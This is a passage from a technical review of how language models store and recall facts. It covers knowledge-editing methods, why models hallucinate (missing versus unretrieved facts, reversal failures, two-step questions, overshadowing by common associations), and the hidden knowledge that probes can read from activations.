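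Two benchmarks directly test the consequences of an edit. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes RippleEdits as a test of whether a model updates related facts that the edit has made inconsistent, and MQuAKE as a set of questions that combine several edited facts. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues reporting that edited models often fail at such multi-step questions.

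One would expect this failure if the subject's vector contains a separate entry for each relation, as in the small models of Ravfogel and colleagues. Replacing the entry for the city would leave the entry for the country unchanged. If the model worked out the country from the city, its answer about the country would change too, but if it recalls both directly, nothing keeps the two consistent.

### Methods from late 2026

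*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent the collapse under sequential editing. MEMIT works much better when it makes all its edits in one large batch. When it makes them in sequence, it calculates each edit without accounting for the earlier ones, so later edits disturb earlier ones. The new method keeps a running total of all the keys edited so far and uses it, along with the current and original weights, to calculate the weights that a single batch would have produced.

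The equivalence is exact if the method edits one layer, or several layers independently. Liu and colleagues also proved limits on how large the edited weights can become. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits. For methods that take earlier edits into account, such as AlphaEdit, it rises with the logarithm of that number. For the new method, it stays constant.

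After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, made one at a time, the edited answer was the top prediction for 91.3 per cent of CounterFact prompts, and the model's general abilities were almost unchanged. But only 49.0 per cent of the edits carried over to other wordings, and the score for leaving unrelated answers alone was 8.8 per cent. That score had already fallen to 11.3 per cent after the first 1,000 edits, so a method can be stable over a long sequence of edits and still change answers about other subjects.

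In *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead change how the target vector is chosen. The overlap between two edits' weight changes is proportional to rₐ · r_b, the dot product of their output differences. They add a penalty that pushes most entries of each difference toward zero, which makes two edits less likely to use the same dimensions. In Qwen2.5-7B, this roughly halved the average size of rₐ · r_b. After 2,000 edits, the model's top prediction matched the original model's on 70.0 per cent of unrelated prompts, compared with 41.9 per cent for MEMIT.

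The stricter protocols have been only partly applied to this work. Chen and colleagues report exact matches in text that the model generates without teacher forcing. For GPT-2 XL, their method scored 87.6 per cent without teacher forcing and 95.3 per cent with it. On reworded prompts, the scores were 46.3 and 84.3 per cent. However, they made all of their edits in a single batch, and their main experiments include no negated prompts. The main experiments on the sequential method use CounterFact, zsRE and benchmarks of general ability, and include neither generation without teacher forcing nor negated prompts. The method may well have stopped later edits from erasing earlier ones, but whether its edits survive a negated question is unknown.

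### What a successful edit shows about recall

Edits provide good evidence of how a model gets from a name to an answer. ROME changes only what one MLP layer adds, and it calculates the change for the subject's last token, yet the model gives the new answer under many wordings. When Meng and colleagues edited attention in the late layers, the model repeated the new answer but didn't apply it properly in other contexts. Later components must therefore use the subject's vector in much the same way for different wordings, as the account of enrichment and extraction predicts.

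Edits are much weaker evidence about storage. Hase and colleagues found that edits can work in layers where causal tracing shows little effect. One reason may be that ROME uses gradient descent to find a vector, v*, that produces the new word, and this vector need not resemble the one the model would have formed if it had learned the fact in training. The abnormal attention in GPT-J suggests that the two often differ.

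It is also unclear how much of the old fact remains. Park and colleagues used MEMIT to make edits such as changing Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, then placed a related sentence before the prompt. The share of edits that succeeded fell from 90.9 per cent without this sentence to 72.7 per cent when it was built around a rare word connected to the old answer. In the Tim Cook example, the sentence mentioned the iPhone, and the logit lens showed "Apple" gradually returning in the later layers.

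One explanation is that other layers still supply Cook's old employer and that the context makes the model favour it again. Another is that "iPhone" can suggest "Apple" without any information about Cook, much as one attention head in GPT-2 links "iPod" to "Apple". Sentences built around common words connected to the old answer reduced success only slightly, to 88.0 per cent, which favours the second explanation. To distinguish the two, researchers could mention the iPhone before a prompt about someone who never worked for Apple and see whether "Apple" gains as much probability as it does for Cook.

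## Errors that start with missing or weakly stored facts

When enrichment adds little to the vector at the end of a name, relation heads and the MLP layers at the last position still promote answers of the right type. In the invented example about the Colosseum, if the subject heads add nothing, "Italy", "France" and "Spain" each get a probability of 0.31 and "Rome" gets 0.07. The model will probably name a country, and which one depends on small differences, such as how often each country follows those words in the training text.

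This would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku named a sport for Michael Batkin rather than, for example, a city. Some models also have features that respond to familiar names and affect whether the model answers, but a model that only predicts text has to continue the sentence either way.

### Weak enrichment and failed selection

A model may retrieve a fact and then select something else, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact was missing. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, tried to separate the two cases in Llama-2 (7 billion weights), Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They used about 80,000 prompts such as "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is". For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the output of every MLP layer at the last token of the subject and looked for the true answer. They counted the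 error as a failure of extraction if the true answer ranked in the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary in at least one layer, and as a failure of enrichment otherwise.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Errors from enrichment (%) | Errors from extraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8 | 30.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-J | 26.6 | 67.3 | 32.7 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general knowledge than the other two models. But GPT-J answered slightly more prompts correctly than Pythia, so the shares must partly reflect something else, such as how readable each model's MLP outputs are through the logit lens. The rule is also lenient, because if 32 layers ranked the vocabulary independently and at random, the true answer would reach the top 1 per cent in at least one layer 28 per cent of the time. Some of the errors in the last column may therefore involve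 facts the model never retrieved.

In extraction errors, the false answer is usually strongly associated with the subject, whereas in enrichment errors it often has little to do with the subject. Llama-2's answer that Vladimir Nabokov was born in Russia was counted as an extraction error, although it is correct and the dataset wrongly lists Germany. In an enrichment error, Llama-2 completed "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April", where the researchers wanted "Ukraine". "Formed in April" is ordinary English, although the researchers describe such answers as often nonsensical. The relation words had promoted a word that fits the sentence, which allows a date as well as a country. The scoring made such an answer more likely because it considered only capitalised words, which ruled out a year such as 1964.

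Enrichment errors were also harder to overturn. When the researchers added random noise to the subject's input vectors, the false answer stayed ahead of the true one 86 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for extraction errors. A third sign, the model's uncertainty, is unreliable. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but the average entropy in their results is slightly lower for these errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76).

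To test for causation, the researchers kept only the noise that happened to make the true answer more probable than the false one, then swapped single activations between runs with and without that noise. The largest effects were in lower MLP layers for enrichment errors and in upper attention layers for extraction errors, as expected if the two types of error have different origins. But random noise contains no information about the subject, so it probably helps by weakening the false answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where the false answer arises than of where the true answer is lost.

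### Model size and the frequency of a topic

If weak storage causes many errors, recall should improve with model size and with how often a topic appears in the training text. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "Health" to "School dropout prevention in rural areas". An automated service checked each title, author, year, journal and identifier against public databases. A quality score from 0 to 1 combined the accuracy of these details with the reference's relevance to the topic. Smith co-founded the checking service, but the other four authors tested it against human ratings, and it never certified an invented reference as real.

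The reasoning behind their formula resembles that for an associative memory, in which the overlap between stored concepts, typically about 1/√N in N dimensions, causes interference. Smith and colleagues assume that the concept's own signal, s, grows with the number of times, f, that it appears in training. The model recalls the concept when

s(f) > 1/√N

More frequent concepts have a stronger signal, and larger models have less noise. The logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is log s(f) + ½ log N. If s is a power of f, and N is a power of the model's size, this becomes a weighted sum of the logarithms of frequency and size. Nobody outside the companies knows how often a topic appears in most training sets, so Smith and colleagues used S, the number of works on the topic in the OpenAlex database, as a substitute. They fitted

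quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of weights in billions. Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into one between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The formula gives these values for three of the topics:

| Topic | Works in OpenAlex | 8 billion weights | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
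| Malaria prevention | 13,463 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Biometric voter registration | 171 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

Making a model ten times larger adds 1.48 inside the formula. A topic would need more than a thousand times as many works to gain as much from frequency alone. By this formula, a model would need tens of trillions of weights to reach a quality of 0.9 on the rarest topic, which has 32 works.

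Smith and colleagues describe three regimes along the curve. At the bottom, models fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used an author called Smith in all 24 topics. A reference needs a surname, so the model supplies a common one, much as it names some sport for an unknown athlete. In the middle regime, quality rises steadily, and models often recall a real paper but get some details wrong. At the top, the gains level off. Larger models also get more obscure references right. Those that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-weight version.

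The fit accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation across 16 models and 24 topics (R² = 0.599). Size alone accounts for 42 per cent. These 16 are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The formula could not cover all 38 models because the other 22 include models that use only some of their weights at a time and closed models of unknown size. For 37 of the 38, though, quality was higher on topics with more published works (median rank correlation 0.55).

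Training explains some of the remaining 40 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, which is the same size, scored 0.05. Llama 3.1 8B also beat the larger Gemma 3 27B, which scored 0.22. OpenAlex counts are only a rough guide to frequency, because a topic with more papers has more facts to learn as well as more repetition of each one. The models chose which references to give and could favour famous ones, so the scores probably overstate how well they would answer questions about particular papers.

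The result supports the signal-to-noise account only indirectly. Smith and colleagues did not examine activations, and they chose the logistic curve because it keeps the score between 0 and 1. A straight line in the same two variables explains 57 per cent of the variation, almost as much as the logistic curve. To show that frequency causes better recall, researchers would have to train models on text in which they control how often each fact appears.

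### How facts form during training

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models, mostly with 8 layers and 44 million weights, on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The tests used new wordings, so a model could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

Learning had three phases. First, the models quickly learned how common each attribute was. If a tenth of the people came from Shanghai, a model in this phase would give everyone a probability of about 0.1 of coming from Shanghai. Performance then plateaued for a long time before the models began to learn about individuals. Doubling the number of people made this plateau about 1.75 times as long. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but the models then learned more slowly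 about people who appeared rarely.

Attention was changing during the plateau even though the answers were not improving. Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch but replaced its attention weights with those of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. Their explanation is that until attention connects the answer to the name, an error in the answer does little to correct how the model processes the name.

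*Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, seems to report the opposite order. The researchers followed Pythia 1.4B through 32 checkpoints. For facts that the finished model recalled, MLP layers in the lower half learned to promote the true answer during roughly the first half of training, and upper attention layers did so only afterwards. For errors traced mainly to the lower layers, the lower MLP layers never learned to promote the true answer. For errors traced to the upper layers, the MLP layers developed normally but attention did not.

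The two findings may be compatible because Zucchet and colleagues looked at where attention heads read from, while Yu and colleagues looked for the answer in what the heads copy. A head can learn to attend to a name before the name's vector contains anything useful, but it can copy the answer only once the vector contains it.

During the plateau, the small models spread their probability over the common answers for everyone, including people who were not in the training data. When they began to learn about individuals, they also began to hallucinate, giving confident, wrong answers about people they had not seen. They were still less confident about these people than about those they had seen, so confidence partly distinguished the two groups. The false confidence may arise because a new name partly matches the keys of stored names and retrieves some of their attributes. Zucchet and colleagues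 suggest testing whether the problem gets worse as a model of fixed size stores more people.

A fact can also be partly learned. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The models could judge whether a statement of a fact was true before they could produce the fact themselves. When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed first. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real data. They could neither produce nor verify the least documented facts, could verify but not produce others, and could do both for the best documented.

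### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers usually fine-tune a model after its main training, for example on questions with good answers, and some of those answers will be new to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how training on new answers affects existing knowledge in Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question many times, with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

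The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At first they did no harm, but accuracy on the test questions fell as the model learned them. The relationship was close to linear:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole fine-tuning set. With a set that is half unknown, learning only the known half gives 40.6 per cent, and learning the other half as well reduces this to 36.4. The damage was much greater in an extreme case. After 50 passes through a set of only unknown facts, the model answered 55.8 per cent of the questions it had previously known best, compared with 95.6 per cent when training stopped early. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm.

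A common explanation for why fine-tuning on new facts encourages hallucinations was that it teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the information. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared this explanation with the possibility that new facts interfere with old ones. They first reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts, but stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

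They then taught models invented facts about names that looked real, such as "Bergadena" for a city in Greece, and about random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". If a habit of answering caused the forgetting, both kinds of name should cause similar amounts. If the model were running out of space, the number of facts should matter most. Realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, while a million facts about random codes caused almost none. This is what we would expect from an associative memory, where the harm from a new fact depends on how much its key overlaps with existing keys.

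The damage to old knowledge also seems to occur mainly in the MLP layers. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned small models on new people, the models lost much of their old knowledge within a few hundred steps, while their attention patterns barely changed. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned almost none of the new facts and kept 93 per cent accuracy on the old ones. Training only the MLP layers lowered accuracy on the old facts to 78 per cent, the same as training all the layers.

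For developers who want the model to learn the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation, which adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. The model then learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points from its peak. On Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and answers, it fell by 1.7 points, compared with 7.4 for ordinary fine-tuning.

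In these experiments, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question the model used to answer correctly. The experiments do not measure whether fine-tuning makes a model more likely to guess about facts it never learned, so the older explanation could still be correct for those errors.

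## Errors on facts the model has stored

Yu and colleagues attributed many errors in smaller models to failures to extract stored facts, not to missing facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in much larger models, including some whose weights are not public. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, comparing how well each model reproduced a fact in its original context with how well it answered questions about that fact.

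One example is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. In one test, the model sees the article's text before the word "Boardwalk", usually about 100 words, and has to continue it. In another, a question about the club replaces the last sentence. The model answers eight times, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the answers to either test are right. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it also passes four questions without seeing the article. Two ask where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

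The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when they had to answer immediately. Models designed to write out their reasoning before answering, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

This evidence is behavioural, since the researchers saw only the models' answers. Their definition of "encoded" is open to dispute, because a hundred words of context may let a model work out an answer it never stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. The standard for recall is also stricter, since a model must answer all four questions correctly but pass only one of two encoding tests. If a model had a 0.9 probability of passing each test, independently of the others, it would meet the encoding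 standard for 99 per cent of facts but the recall standard for only 66 per cent, even though no test is harder than another. Results for the same fact are probably correlated, which would make this artificial gap smaller, but the headline figures still exaggerate how much harder recall is than reproduction.

The results for facts that failed the encoding tests give better support for the distinction. Thinking recovered only 5 to 20 per cent of those facts, so the tests identify facts that a model can retrieve by thinking.

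Model size affected encoding more than recall. The share of facts that Gemma 3 had not encoded and could not infer fell from 85 per cent in the 1-billion-weight version to 23 per cent in the 27-billion-weight version. Recall failures were more common in the larger version, partly because a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from popular pages. It directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the encoded facts from rarely visited pages and 84.6 per cent of those from popular ones. Some errors on obscure topics may therefore occur because the model fails to recall a fact it has encoded.

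### Reversed questions

A model that has learned a fact in one order often cannot recall it in the reverse order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given the description and asked for the name, the models assigned the right name no higher probability than random words.

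An associative memory, which stores this fact as the matrix vkᵀ, has the same limitation. Here k is the key for Barrington and v is the value for her film. If both vectors have length 1, the two possible lookups give

(vkᵀ)k = v(k · k) = v

(vkᵀ)v = v(k · v) ≈ 0

The key for Barrington retrieves the film, but the vector for the film retrieves almost nothing because it is nearly perpendicular to that key. To answer the reversed question, the model needs a second association, with the film as the key and Barrington as the value. Training on the original sentence does little to create this association, because the model predicts each token only from earlier tokens, so it never has to predict "Barrington" from the film.

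Experiments with different training methods support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns to fill in missing stretches of text. On one reversed task, GLM reached about 80 per cent accuracy and Llama 0 per cent. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping the words within each name in their normal order. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They argue that ordinary training on the whole internet does not solve the problem because most facts are rare, so many may appear in only one order.

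Reversing the question has a milder effect on recall of real facts in large models. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74 per cent when they were reversed. The web probably states many of these facts in both orders.

With multiple-choice questions, reversed questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and fail to recall it in one. But the forward association alone may explain the result. If the options include "Oasis", the model can retrieve "Boardwalk" from that name and match it to the question. It can't do this with an open question, because the prompt doesn't include the name. The model can therefore recognize the right answer even if it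 has no stored link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

### Two-step questions

A model can also fail to answer a question because it needs to recall two facts in sequence. In the Dallas example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to find the state, Texas, before it can find the capital, Austin. Besides exchanging Texas for California, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Dallas, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, it gave answers that were not capitals. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the two steps, so a correct answer to such a question does not prove that the model took both.

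In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied why the two-step route fails. They tested six Llama and Pythia models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They counted a wrong answer as a failure only if the model could complete each step separately. For this prompt, the model had to be able to name John Lennon as the performer and Yoko Ono as Lennon's spouse, yet fail to answer the combined question.

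To see when the model identified Lennon, the researchers took the vector at the word "Imagine" and inserted it into a different prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. They could decode the intermediate person or thing in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, usually from an early layer. The final answer appeared later, at the last token of the prompt.

The order matters because a prompt passes through each layer only once. If, for example, layers 5 to 12 can supply facts about Lennon but the model doesn't identify him until layer 14, the layers it needs have already run. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it did not. But in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier when the model answered incorrectly, so these averages are weak evidence that identifying the intermediate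 answer late causes the errors.

Biran and colleagues tested the idea more directly by copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and running the model on from there. This lets the information pass through the layers it missed. Depending on the model and the token, the method produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions. They counted a question as fixed if any pair of later and earlier layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Many failures are therefore recoverable, but with so many attempts per question, some of the successes could have other causes.

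### Writing before answering

Writing out intermediate steps is a simpler solution to the timing problem. If the model writes "John Lennon" before it answers, the name enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can process it. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than copying vectors between layers.

It is less obvious why thinking should help with a single fact, such as where Oasis first played. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that thinking let models reach answers they otherwise almost never produced. Calderon and colleagues summarise two mechanisms from this work. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, and related facts it writes down can prime the right answer. For example, a sentence about the band's early years in Manchester might make "Boardwalk" more likely than the question alone would.

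Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare pages and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. In models designed for thinking, it also made repeated answers more consistently correct. This counts against an alternative explanation that Calderon and colleagues considered, that thinking simply produces more varied answers, some of which happen to be right.

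Models do not necessarily use thinking well for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia and search questions. Explicitly telling them to think step by step improved their recall, although such models don't need this instruction for mathematics or code. Further training with rewards for correct answers also helped. However, Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model invented a fact while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be false.

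### When a common association wins

In other errors, a more common answer displaces the right one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) called this knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When a question contains several conditions, one can dominate the rest, and the model merges separate facts into a false statement. This happens even if the training text contains only true statements. In one of their later examples, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un". The country influenced the answer far more than the word "singer" did.

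The additive account of recall would predict this if "North Korea" adds more to the score of "Kim Jong Un" than "singer" adds to the score of any singer. Training may do little to correct the imbalance. If ten sentences with the same wording lead to one answer, and an eleventh that differs in one word leads to another, a model that ignores that word still gets ten of the eleven right.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured the effect by training models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. They varied how much more often the common association appeared than the rare one, from twice to 100 times as often. Their measure, R, is the rate at which the common answer wrongly follows the rare prompt, divided by the rate at which it correctly follows the common one. They found that

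R = α log(P / P₀)

where P is the ratio of the two frequencies, and α and P₀ are constants. Each tenfold increase in P therefore adds the same amount to R. The law can only hold over a limited range, because the rate of errors cannot exceed 100 per cent. R also rose with the share of the prompt that the two associations have in common. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary language, these laws predicted the error rates with an average relative error of 8 per cent.

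More surprisingly, R also rose with the logarithm of model size, although Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall obscure references better. The two findings may be compatible, because R measures competition between two associations in a controlled training set. A larger model in ordinary use also stores more facts, so it could make fewer errors overall even if competition causes a larger share of them.

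Not every example of overshadowing involves a stored fact. A model that names Kim Jong Un may not be able to name any North Korean singer. To bring out answers that are available, Zhang and colleagues compare the model's probabilities for the full prompt with those for a prompt that hides the neglected word. Each candidate's new score is

log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt with the word hidden)

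Suppose that hiding "singer" raises the probability of "Kim Jong Un" from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers that of a real singer from 0.1 to 0.01. Their scores are −0.22 and 2.30, so the method chooses the singer. On the researchers' own test of overshadowing, this method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 20.8 to 46.8 per cent. For about a quarter of the questions, it therefore recovered a right answer that the model had ranked below another.

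A famous name can compete with a lesser-known one in the same way. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt about Elon Ganor in which "Elon" and "tech" led the model to "Musk". *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) looks for this competition in attention heads and proposes changing the connections between components to weaken the dominant association.

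### The selection margin

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measure such competition at the last step, where the model scores every token. The selection margin is the score of the right answer's first token minus the score of its strongest competitor, so it is negative when the competitor scores higher.

They split the margin into two parts. The first is a baseline, which they get by averaging the final vector over many questions and calculating each token's score from that average. The second is what the current question adds:

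margin = (baseline for right answer − baseline for competitor) + (evidence for right answer − evidence for competitor)

Suppose a model has to name the city where someone was born. Averaged over all questions, the right city scores 2.5 and the wrong one 4.0, so the baseline part of the margin (right minus wrong) is −1.5. This question adds 1.5 to the right city and 1.0 to the wrong one, so the evidence part is +0.5. The totals are 4.0 for the right city and 5.0 for the wrong one, a margin of −1.0. The model gives the wrong answer even though the evidence specific to the question favours the right one.

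Ruscio and Thompson asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights 500 questions each. In 67 to 82 per cent of the failures, the baseline favoured the wrong token that won. Part of this pattern results from the comparison itself, because a token with a high baseline is more likely to become the strongest competitor. Baseline scores were also higher for tokens common in ordinary text, with correlations of about 0.50 to 0.57. When the researchers removed the direction associated with frequency from the final vector, the right token won in only 1.7 to 5.4 per cent of the failures. A preference for common words therefore contributes to the errors but seldom explains them alone.

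The researchers got a much larger effect by raising the final vector's support for the right token to the median level in the model's correct answers. The right token then ranked first in 83 to 92 per cent of the failures, compared with less than 1 per cent for a random change of the same size. Adjusting the support for the competing token instead worked in only 3 to 8 per cent. In five newer Qwen3 models, the success rate ranged from 47 per cent with 0.6 billion weights to 85 per cent with 14 billion. The intervention requires the researcher to know the right answer, and its success is partly guaranteed by design because it directly raises that answer's score. It shows how much support would have been enough, but doesn't explain why the support was missing.

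To investigate the cause, Ruscio and Thompson looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another, such as "Question:" and "Answer:" instead of "Q:" and "A:". They found 18 to 45 such pairs of prompts per model. Just before the last quarter of the layers, they copied the vector at the last token from the successful prompt into the failed one. The model then chose the correct token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with at most 12 per cent when the vector came from a different question. The weights are the same in both runs, so the fact was in the model and the failed prompt did not retrieve it strongly enough. Calderon and colleagues found no significant overall difference between their two styles of wording, but a change with no average effect can still help with some facts and hurt with others.

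Recovering the first token of an answer often does not recover the whole answer. When the researchers raised the first token's support during generation, the models began with the right token in 83 to 93 per cent of the failures but gave a correct full answer in only 31 to 38 per cent. Many names share a first token, such as "New" in "New York" and "New Delhi". The model also has to retrieve the rest of the name in later passes, and the intervention does not change those passes.

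An earlier version of the paper mistakenly normalised the final vector twice. It divided models into those that lacked support for the right answer and those in which a competing answer was too strong. Ruscio and Thompson corrected the error in the current version and withdrew the division, since both situations occur within the same model.

### Hidden knowledge

One might say that a model knows the right answer to a question if the answer is present inside it, even when it does not reach the output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made this idea measurable in *Inside-Out*. They collect many possible answers to a question, pair each right answer with each wrong one, and count how often a score ranks the right answer higher. The score can be external, based on the model's output probabilities, or internal, based on its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score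 ranks answers better than every external one.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
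| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, yet Gemma would usually write "BMW". By this definition, Gemma has perfect hidden knowledge of the answer. But the probe gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right and barely separates "Volvo" from "BMW Group".

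Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. On average, the probe scored 40 per cent higher than the best external method, but the advantage ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added that answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

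Whether these answers count as known depends partly on the definition of knowledge. The probe's task supports Gekhman and colleagues' view, because the probe has to separate plausible answers to the same question, and a general signal of the model's uncertainty would not be enough for that. They also trained the probe on different facts from those in the test, so it could not simply have learned the test answers.

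However, the probe reads the model's activations after the model has received both the question and a proposed answer. As in a multiple-choice test, the answer can prompt retrieval of the missing information. For example, "Volvo Buses" may bring up facts about buses that "Volvo B58" does not. In that case, the probe shows that the model has enough information to recognise the answer, but not that it can retrieve the answer from the question alone. A model can also recognise incompatible answers as true. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on an updated version of an invented fact, the models switched to the new answer when asked to recall the fact, but classified both the old and new answers as true.

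Ruscio and Thompson's test is stricter in that the model sees only the question. They checked whether, in the middle layers, the right token ranked above other answers to the same kind of question. It did in 23 to 43 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the method of reading the vector. But all three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent, and a control probe trained on random labels found a supposedly right answer in 10 to 15 per cent. Among failures with similar margins, raising support for the right token brought it to the output less often when it was readable with the logit lens than when it was not, in all eight models.

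In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found a similar ambiguity in three small models that had to name objects from descriptions. Middle-layer activations contained information about the name in every model, but transferring only one vector gave weak evidence of this. Comparing successful and failed naming gave different results in different models.

If a probe can decode an answer from a model, that is good evidence that the model has stored something relevant, but it doesn't show that the model can answer the question. Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose the best of 1,000 sampled answers, which raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent when they added the right answer to the list wherever the model had failed to produce it, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't do this.

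## How a model decides between answering and declining

Chat models can decline to answer when they cannot recall a fact, instead of giving a false answer, because developers train them to do so. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in the chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. Outside that format, it guessed a sport.

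A model can decline at the right times only if it has an internal signal of whether it can recall the answer and that signal affects the first words of its response. Researchers have found such signals in several models. The best-studied ones respond to whether a name is familiar, which is not quite the same as whether the model can answer the question.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

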